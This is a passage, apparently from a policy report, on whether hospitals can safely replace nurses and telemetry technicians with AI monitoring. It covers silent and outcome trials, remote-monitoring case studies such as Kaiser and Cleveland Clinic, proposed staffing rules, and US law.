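| Replace nurses who work on the ward now | The ward with all its posts filled |
| Add an AI and keep the staff | The ward as it is |
| Watch patients during hours when nobody does | Nobody |

Suppose a fully staffed ward gets help in time for 80 of 100 deteriorating patients, the same ward with too few nurses does so for 60, and an AI does so for 70. The developer can truthfully advertise that its AI outperforms the ward at its current staffing. But if the hospital then uses the AI instead of filling its empty posts, 10 fewer patients in every 100 will get help in time than if it had hired the nurses.

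The standard can also fall over time. A hospital that cuts two nurses this year will compare next year's AI with a weaker ward, so the new AI will pass more easily. To prevent this, the hospital could test its fully staffed ward before the first cut and keep that result as the standard.

Comparing an AI with having nobody watch the patient is fair for a patient at home or in the hours between checks on a ward. But almost any working system will do better than that, so the result is little help in judging whether the AI could do a nurse's job.

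The nurses' results may be poor, as they were in PRONTO's count of calls. An AI that made a call on 50% of the patient-days that required one would nearly double the nurses' rate in PRONTO but still miss the other half. A hospital should therefore publish how many patients the nurses and the AI each missed, not just which did better.

### Silent trials

A system that passes its function tests can move on to a silent trial, in which it runs on real patients in real time but staff can't see its output. *The silent trial* describes a trial of a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is due to a blockage. The model's AUROC had been 0.90, but in the silent trial it was 0.50, no better than guessing. No patient's care depended on these predictions. The infants' ages, the side of the blockage and the image format differed from those in the earlier data. After the researchers corrected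 these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

The AI would run on a ward without the nurses seeing its alarms. Reviewers would decide which patients were really deteriorating, without knowing whether a nurse or the AI had raised the alarm. The hospital could then count the deteriorating patients detected only by the nurses and those detected only by the AI. If it plans to replace nurses, the patients detected only by the nurses matter most. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early outcome that is closely related to the one that matters, which on a ward could be the time from the first sign of deterioration to the first alarm.

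The trial has to include enough events. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the calculation is:

Events needed = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 139

At the Mayo event rate, observing 139 events would take about 25,600 patient-shifts. One ward of 30 patients would need more than nine months, but a large hospital could do it in about four weeks using ten such wards. A tester can simulate 139 emergencies in an afternoon, which is a good reason to start with a simulator.

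A silent trial can make an AI look better than it will be once it replaces the nurses, because they are still taking the extra readings and writing the comments that the AI may rely on. The hospital can hide those entries from the AI during the trial, as in the rerun. The trial can also make the AI look worse than it is, because a correct alarm may count as false if a nurse treats the patient early and he recovers. The reviewers therefore have to look at more than transfers and deaths.

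A silent trial can't show whether staff would act on the AI's alarms or grow tired of them, because staff don't see the alarms. *TRIAGE* points out that measuring these effects requires a trial in which clinicians see the output.

The hospital also needs a rule for when to act on the AI's alerts during a silent trial. If the AI flags a man whom nobody has visited for four hours, it would be wrong to let him die for the sake of the data. An independent doctor could see the most serious alerts and step in. Hospitals will probably have to write such rules themselves, since the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a finding that no formal guidance exists for silent trials of AI in health care.

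### Why outcome trials cannot screen every system

The most convincing evidence would be a randomized trial showing that no more patients die with the AI than with the nurses. Because some difference will always occur by chance, the trial has to rule out an increase in deaths larger than a chosen margin. In the large English ward study, 5.1% of patients died within 30 days, and one day of low RN staffing was associated with a 7.9% higher hazard of death. That is a rise of about 0.4 percentage points, or four more deaths per 1,000 patients, which is a reasonable margin to start from.

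Suppose the AI is in fact exactly as safe as the nurses, and the trial should have an 80% chance of showing it. Suppose also that an AI that really causes four extra deaths per 1,000 should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The number of patients needed in each group is:

2 × 0.051 × 0.949 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.004² ≈ 47,500

The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% limit and the 0.842 from the 80% chance.

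This assumes that the trial assigns each patient separately. But a hospital would normally give the AI to a whole ward, and patients on the same ward share doctors, rooms and routines. Statisticians measure the resulting similarity in outcomes with the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. If this correlation is 0.005 and each ward contributes 1,000 patients, the required number of patients grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.005, or about 6. Each group then needs about 285,000 patients.

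The whole trial would take 570,000 patients on 570 wards, nearly as many patients as the English study drew from five years of existing records. Running the trial for longer would reduce the number of wards only a little, because each group would need about 237 wards even with unlimited patients per ward. These figures assume the correlation is 0.005. If it were 0.001, about 95,000 patients per group would be enough, still more than the whole CONCERN trial had.

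Many people would think a margin of four extra deaths per 1,000 is far too high, but halving it would quadruple the number of patients the trial needs. By the time the results came in, the developer would have replaced the AI with a new version.

Hospitals therefore can't use outcome trials to screen every system they might buy. Function tests have to come first, because they are cheap enough to repeat for each new version and, before any patient is involved, can rule out an agent that misses obvious emergencies. Silent trials can then test the systems that pass, and a few of those may justify a trial that counts deaths. Passing the earlier tests doesn't prove that an AI is safe, so hospitals would still have to watch the AI's results once it is in use.

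### If an AI gets the same results by other means

A developer may object that function tests reward an AI for imitating a nurse. A chest patch might detect the man's rising breathing rate at midnight, so that he is already in surgery at 2 a.m., when a nurse would have noticed that he looked gray. Deaths fell on the British wards where software paged the response team, although nobody had designed the software to reproduce a nurse's worry.

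This objection is valid against any test that prescribes a method, so a function test should specify only what has to happen for the patient and by when. If the ordering software blocks a tenfold overdose from being entered, the hospital passes the planted-order test even though nobody intercepted anything. The rerun is an exception because a system that works very well with nurses' entries can still fail it by relying on them, though that failure doesn't matter if the hospital keeps its nurses.

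An AI might also fail one test and still save more patients overall. For example, it might miss a few gray-faced men with normal readings but get antibiotics to hundreds of other patients an hour earlier. Function tests can't measure whether the earlier treatment outweighs the missed cases, so the developer would need to run an outcome trial, with nurses still on the ward as a backup.

A trial to show that an AI reduces deaths could be smaller if the benefit is large. Showing a drop in the death rate from 5.1% to 4.1% would take about 41,000 patients per group under the same assumptions, compared with 285,000 to show that the AI is no worse than the nurses. The CONCERN trial had about 30,000 stays per group, so a developer who expects a benefit of that size can realistically test for it. A developer who claims only that the AI is as good as a nurse will find that much harder to prove by counting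 deaths.

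## Who should watch the patient and the AI when staff are replaced

Once a ward uses an AI, somebody has to check how well it works, and somebody still has to watch the patients. A hospital can easily assign a nurse to check the AI and assume that the patients are being watched too.

### Approving alerts and caring for patients

Overseeing an AI's outputs is a different job from caring for a patient. Suppose a nurse in an office reviews the alerts that software raises about 300 patients. She opens each record, decides whether the alert makes sense, and passes it on or dismisses it. She may do this very well without ever caring for a patient, which means going to his room, noticing that he has turned gray, and persisting until someone treats him.

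She also sees only the patients the software has flagged, so she can dismiss false alarms but can't catch patients it missed. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a warning system at Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California that detects 49% of deteriorations. With a system like that, 51 of every 100 deteriorating patients would never appear on her screen. If she wrongly dismissed one in ten correct alerts, only about 44 of the 100 would be caught, and the other 56 would depend on whoever is on the ward.

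Oversight also uses some of the time the AI saves. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before a heart procedure. The head of the unit told Scientific American that Sofiya saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week. Denash Forbes, a nurse there for 37 years, testified to the City Council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. If the time spent checking wasn't subtracted from the 200 hours, the real saving is smaller.

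### Automation bias, lost skills and too many alarms

People who supervise a machine tend to agree with it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were right only about 45% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was correct. A nurse who approves alerts from a record may be in a weaker position, because the radiologists at least had the image in front of them.

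Staff can also trust a system too little. Escobar and colleagues cite a hospital that automated the English early warning score, NEWS. Nurses there largely ignored the score, and the number of alerts frustrated staff.

Clinicians can lose skills when a machine does the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, followed doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. Working without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterward. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review, cites interviews with six German intensive care nurses who thought remote monitoring could make patients safer but feared losing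 clinical skills and contact with patients.

The number of alarms is also a problem. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients with chest pain whose heart monitors raised 4.7 alarms an hour, or about 56 per patient in a 12-hour shift. The monitoring changed treatment for only 0.2% of these patients. Training can help somewhat. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, an inexpensive reminder was associated with 15% to 23% faster responses in intensive care. But even when nurses respond faster, false alarms still take them away from other patients.

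UC Davis Health in California had a similar experience with BioButton, a chest sensor it introduced on a bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients much faster. The hospital dropped the sensor after about a year, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The hospital could drop it easily because it had kept its nurses and old monitors.

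### Four ways to watch from a distance

Hospitals have tried several ways of dividing the work between people on the ward and people or machines elsewhere:

| Arrangement | Who or what watches | Who judges the warning | Who goes to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente wards | Software that reads the record every hour | A remote nurse | A rapid response nurse with no other patients |
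| Cleveland Clinic telemetry | Technicians in another building | The same technicians | The ward nurse or the emergency team |
| Remote intensive care in Brazil | Bedside staff, with a remote doctor on daily rounds | Bedside staff and the remote doctor | Bedside staff |
| Oxevision on British mental health wards | A camera in the bedroom | Ward staff | Ward staff |

### Kaiser: remote nurses and a nurse who is free to come

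Kaiser's system separates oversight from care and assigns each to a different nurse:

1. Every hour, software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care in the next 12 hours.
2. If the risk reaches 8%, an alert goes to a specially trained remote nurse. The ward's staff don't see it.
3. The remote nurse reviews the record and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse.
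4. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and calls the doctor.
5. The doctor decides on treatment, intensive care or palliative care.
6. The remote nurse keeps following the case to make sure that staff carry out the agreed steps.

The software raises about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Most patients who have just crossed the 8% threshold won't deteriorate in the next 12 hours, so false alarms are part of the design. The remote nurse screens the alerts first, but Elven Mitchell estimates that about half of alerts are false, which suggests that many false alarms still get past that nurse.

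Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals in turn between 2016 and 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the software would have raised an alert but wasn't yet in use. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second died. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse with the system (0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02), so the extra attention to flagged patients doesn't seem to have harmed the others.

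The team estimates that the system prevented three deaths per 1,000 ward patients, or 520 a year among about 153,000 hospital stays. Three per 1,000 stays would be about 460 deaths, so the estimate of 520 is probably a little high.

The cause of the lower death rate is less certain than the figures themselves. Kaiser didn't randomize patients, and Escobar and colleagues found no clear change in vital-sign checks or treatments that could explain it. They can't rule out that a broader change in the hospitals' culture was responsible. They also cite a smaller randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which alerts to a response team shortened hospital stays but didn't reduce deaths.

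Other hospitals send alerts straight to the response team, without a remote nurse. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey does this with Epic's deterioration score, and *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports 18% lower mortality. A Saudi hospital did something similar with vital signs. *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* (Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues, 2022) reports that resuscitations there fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days, though this was a before-and-after study. At Duke University Hospital, one charge nurse on the response team gets 8.7 such pages a day, according to the hospital's innovation institute, DIHI.

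In all of these hospitals, the warning goes to someone whose job is to respond to it. Kaiser's rapid response nurses are on duty day and night and have no regular patients. The results are a good argument for adding such a nurse, but they don't show that a hospital with this software can manage with fewer ward nurses.

### Cleveland: technicians in another building

Cleveland Clinic moved its telemetry technicians to an off-site center that covers several hospitals. In 2016, Daniel Cantillon and colleagues published results from the center's first 13 months. The clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* reports that the center monitored 99,048 patients and notified ward staff 410,534 times, about four times per patient.

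The emergency team was called to 3,243 patients, of whom 979 had shown a change in heart rate or rhythm during the hour before. The technicians detected the problem and correctly notified staff in 772 of these cases (79%), a good result for the cases a heart monitor can detect. In the remaining 2,264 emergencies (70%), the monitor showed no such change in the final hour, so somebody had to notice the problem another way.

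The technicians could also call the emergency team directly, and did so for 105 patients. Of these, 27 went into cardiac arrest, and the team revived 25 (93%). According to *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring*, the 93% counts patients whose circulation returned, and many such patients die later in their stay. Cleveland Clinic's comparison of this figure with a national survival rate of about 24% is therefore unfair.

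The hospital also tightened its rules on who needs telemetry. The number of low-risk patients on monitors fell by 15.5%, while cardiac arrests barely changed, going from 126 to 122. This suggests that a hospital can monitor fewer patients, from farther away, without more arrests.

About 42% of the center's notifications concerned problems such as a loose electrode or a lost signal. A technician miles away can report a loose electrode, but someone on the ward has to reattach it, and the patient's heart isn't monitored until they do.

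### Remote intensive care

The TELESCOPE trial randomly assigned 30 Brazilian intensive care units to usual care or to daily rounds led by a remote intensive care specialist, according to its analysis plan, *Statistical analysis of a cluster-randomized clinical trial*. The remote rounds didn't shorten patients' stays in intensive care. The plan for a follow-up trial, *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, reports that they also didn't improve the measured care processes. It also describes a German trial, ERIC, in which remote support improved care processes but didn't directly improve patients' outcomes.

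The pandemic struck during TELESCOPE and may have strained the units, though ISGlobal, a research institute in Barcelona, says there is no obvious reason why it would have affected the two groups differently. According to the trial's paper, other forms of remote care may still work. TELESCOPE 2 tests one of them in 25 units, with a wider remote team and a quality improvement program. Its protocol, *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices*, scheduled the trial to run until January 2026.

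More favorable results come from weaker studies. *Hospital length of stay falls after tele-ICU implementation in safety-net hospitals* (Hornick, 2026) reports that stays at four American hospitals were 1.7 days shorter 18 months after remote intensive care began. This was another before-and-after comparison, and the doctor who presented it founded a company that sells the service.

TELESCOPE tested remote doctors as an addition to the usual staff, so it can't show what happens when a hospital uses them to save money on doctors in the building. Semuels (2026) raises this concern in *Inside the Troubling Rise of TeleICUs*. Still, if a daily video visit adds little to a staffed unit, a hospital shouldn't expect it to make up for missing staff.

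### Cameras on mental health wards

Oxevision, made by the British company Oxehealth, is an infrared camera on a patient's bedroom wall. It measures pulse and breathing rate and alerts staff to the patient's location and movements. Staff can view up to 15 seconds of video when they take a reading or respond to an alert, according to the systematic review *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*.

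The argument for the camera begins with the problems of ordinary checks. In Britain's high-security psychiatric hospitals, staff mostly check on patients by looking through a window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology*, by Dewa and colleagues, argues that staff can miss an emergency between checks, that entering a room can endanger them, and that waking patients to measure vital signs has been linked to agitation and suicidal behavior.

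Porter and Edwards, in a published comment on the study, object to constant surveillance of people who are already distressed, and to treating it as a form of safety. Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”* that they had reported patients' paranoia and anxiety about the camera, and that people with experience of mental illness helped design the study.

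The camera's effect on patients depends on whether staff use it between room checks or in place of them. At 3 a.m. it can show that a man is breathing 14 times a minute, so staff can let him sleep. It can't show whether he is lying awake planning to harm himself, but a nurse might find out by talking to him. The camera can monitor him between checks, but if the ward drops the checks, he loses some of his contact with people.

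The research can't settle the dispute. The review found nine studies of Oxevision. Eight had conflicts of interest, and the review rated those eight as low quality. In the ninth, which was good, Dewa and colleagues asked staff and patients about their experiences, so it can't show whether fewer patients came to harm. A hospital therefore has no sound basis for replacing room checks with the camera.

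### Rules a hospital could adopt

These results suggest six rules, each protecting something that nurses or technicians now do. The rules are proposals, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Rule | What it protects | What the hospital would write down |
|---|---|---|
| A named person for each patient | Surveillance and worry | Which RN will see this patient on this shift, and who takes over when that RN is busy |
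| Authority to overrule the AI | Interception | Any RN can hold an order that an AI prompted until a doctor decides, and can call for help without an alert |
| Staged removal of staff | Surveillance | Which posts go first, what the hospital measures, and the result at which it restores them |
| Tracking of failure to rescue | The whole process, from noticing to treatment | The rate, and the time from the first sign of trouble to treatment |
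| Reporting of misses | Surveillance and worry | Every patient who deteriorated without an alert, and who noticed |
| Cover for outages | Surveillance and escalation | Who does the AI's work, starting within minutes, when it stops |

The named person has to be able to reach the bed. A remote nurse can check the AI, as at Kaiser, but the hospital should also name someone on the ward. It should do this when one AI supervises another too, even though *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that naming a safety lead made teams of AI agents safer on software and consulting tasks.

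Nurses are unlikely to use their authority to overrule an order if they fear punishment for it. Adam Hart stopped the fluids for his dialysis patient only because he was willing to defy a charge nurse. A hospital could promise not to discipline nurses who hold an order in good faith, and review the held orders every month. It could also use that review to identify nurses who hold too many.

Misses need a separate report because a log of alerts contains only the patients the AI flagged. Reviewers have to start with the patients who got worse and check whether the AI flagged them beforehand. Martha's Rule, which lets patients and families ask for a review, can supply some of these cases.

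### What the rules would mean in Springfield

Once Springfield's technicians are gone, the number of alarms that reach its nurses will depend on how well the new equipment filters them. Cleveland's technicians contacted the ward about four times per patient. One unfiltered monitor, at 4.7 alarms an hour, would sound four alarms in less than an hour. The two studies had different patients, but the comparison shows how much the technicians may have been filtering.

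The hospital could start with one unit and keep the technicians watching alongside the new system for a month. They would log which real alarms the system filtered out and which false ones it passed on. The hospital could switch day shifts over first and night shifts last, because fewer people are around at night to notice a mistake.

Before the first technician leaves, the hospital should decide what drop in performance would bring the technicians back. For example, while the technicians are still there, it could measure the share of life-threatening rhythm alarms for which a nurse reaches the patient within two minutes. If that share later falls by more than five percentage points on a unit, the technicians would return to that unit the next day. They can return only if the hospital still employs them, so it would have to keep enough of them in other jobs until the last unit has passed.

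Each telemetry patient would have a named RN and a named backup. Automatically forwarding alarms to a colleague helps, but if all the nurses on a unit are busy, the alarm just moves from one to the next, so the last person on the list should be someone without patients, such as the charge nurse. For the most dangerous rhythms, the system could page the response team at the same time, as Cleveland's technicians could.

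Someone also has to take over the technicians' other work. Mercy Health's *Telemetry Monitor Technician*, a fuller version of the job advertisement, includes helping the RN with patient care. Loose electrodes will also need fixing. If the hospital doesn't assign these tasks to anyone, the RNs will do them between alarms.

Failure to rescue is the hardest measure for Springfield to use, because a single hospital has too few patients with complications. But the parent company has 49 hospitals, and if each had 200 such patients a year, together they would need only about 15 months of data before the change and 15 after it to detect a rise from 8% to 9%. The company could therefore detect a rise that Springfield can't, especially if it changed its hospitals in turn, as Kaiser did, and compared those that had changed with those still waiting. In the meantime, Springfield could calculate Cleveland's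 measure, which is the share of emergencies following a change in rhythm in which a nurse got a correct warning in time.

If the phones or the network fail, someone with the technicians' skill has to sit at a central screen and read the rhythms. AHRQ, the federal agency for health care quality, advises that anyone who watches telemetry should have proper training. It also describes smaller hospitals where intensive care nurses watch other units' monitors while caring for their own patients. Relying on nurses this way is a poor plan for an emergency, so Springfield could instead train several people on each shift and run a drill every three months, including at night.

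### What law and contracts require

As of December 2026, American law regulates parts of this change, but not the decision to cut a post because software has arrived.

- **Nursing care.** Under federal rules, a hospital that treats Medicare patients must provide nursing day and night, and an RN must supervise and evaluate each patient's nursing care. A hospital can't legally leave its patients to an AI alone, but the rules set no number of patients per nurse.
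- **Devices.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates heart monitors and their rhythm alarms as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. One condition is that they can review the basis for its advice themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. That assumes a clinician with enough time to disagree. FDA review also concerns the product, not how many nurses a hospital employs after buying it.
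- **Titles.** Since January 2026, Oregon has barred AI from using the title of nurse, and California has barred AI products from implying that they hold a health care license. These laws restrict what a company can call its product, but it can still sell the same product under another name.
- **Staffing ratios.** California allows at most five patients per nurse on medical-surgical units and four on telemetry units. Software doesn't count as a nurse, so a hospital there can't use an AI's time savings to assign each nurse seven patients. Ohio requires hospitals to have a staffing plan but sets no ratio. Even California's ratios wouldn't have saved the Springfield jobs, because they count nurses and not technicians.

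Union contracts mostly give staff a right to discuss changes with their employer. Beebe's contract at UC Davis entitled her to a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton, and the nurses' contract at Montefiore requires a meeting if technology reduces staffing. The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) calls the New York contract's protections meaningless. The site is hostile to the union's leadership, but the 12 nurses did lose their jobs. In Springfield, a union contract covers the technicians, and a private employer generally has to bargain over the effects of job cuts even where it can decide on the cuts alone. The union could use those talks to ask for a trial period and a point at which the technicians return.

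Liability is the least settled part. Courts judge a nurse by what a reasonably careful nurse would have done, and a hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and often for its own unsafe systems. A developer may be liable for a defective product, but American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as one. In the European Union, new rules will treat software sold after December 9, 2026, as a product.

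A nurse could face blame for following a wrong alert or for ignoring a correct one. Wells and Park report that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools with no guidance on who is responsible for an error. A written rule about who decides wouldn't bind a court, but it would show what the hospital had asked the nurse to do.

### What the different sides want

Nurses' unions want a say before a tool arrives, and they want a licensed nurse in charge of the decision. Nancy Hagans, president of the New York State Nurses Association, told Scientific American that hospitals sometimes bypass the safeguards that used to govern new medical technology. Most of the nurses the magazine interviewed welcomed tools that had been carefully tested. Unions have jobs to protect, which gives them a reason to stress the dangers. Brad Goettl of the American Nurses Enterprise views AI more favorably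 but shares one complaint, telling Hagland that developers often build tools without nurses, which can add to nurses' work.

Hospitals argue that they can't find enough staff and that technology relieves the nurses they have. Baptist Memorial Health Care's *Virtual nurses lighten the load* makes this case for remote nurses, and Kaiser says that its care teams still make the decisions. Wells and Park reply that the nursing shortage is a myth. This national dispute doesn't settle whether a particular hospital faced a shortage, but the hospital's records can show whether it advertised a post at the going wage and failed to fill it. If so, the AI is filling a gap, but a hospital that removed a nurse or technician from the post can't justify the replacement by citing a shortage.

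Developers tend to say that their products support clinicians and leave the judgment to them. This position also benefits developers legally, because responsibility stays largely with the clinician. It is reasonable as long as the clinician has time to judge. A developer that also advertises hours saved should tell the hospital how many of those hours staff will need to check the product.

Regulators have left most of this to hospitals. The FDA reviews products, and states regulate professional titles and sometimes staffing ratios, but neither usually asks who will go to the patient when an alert sounds. Antonia Villarruel, dean of nursing at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Penn Today's *AI in nursing raises questions about safety, ethics, and human care* that many hospitals eager to adopt AI may lack clear standards for testing it, monitoring it and deciding who is accountable. The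 Medicare rule that an RN must evaluate each patient's care would be a good place to start. Medicare could require a hospital that removes monitoring staff to state in writing who does their work, and to report the patients that both that person and the AI missed.
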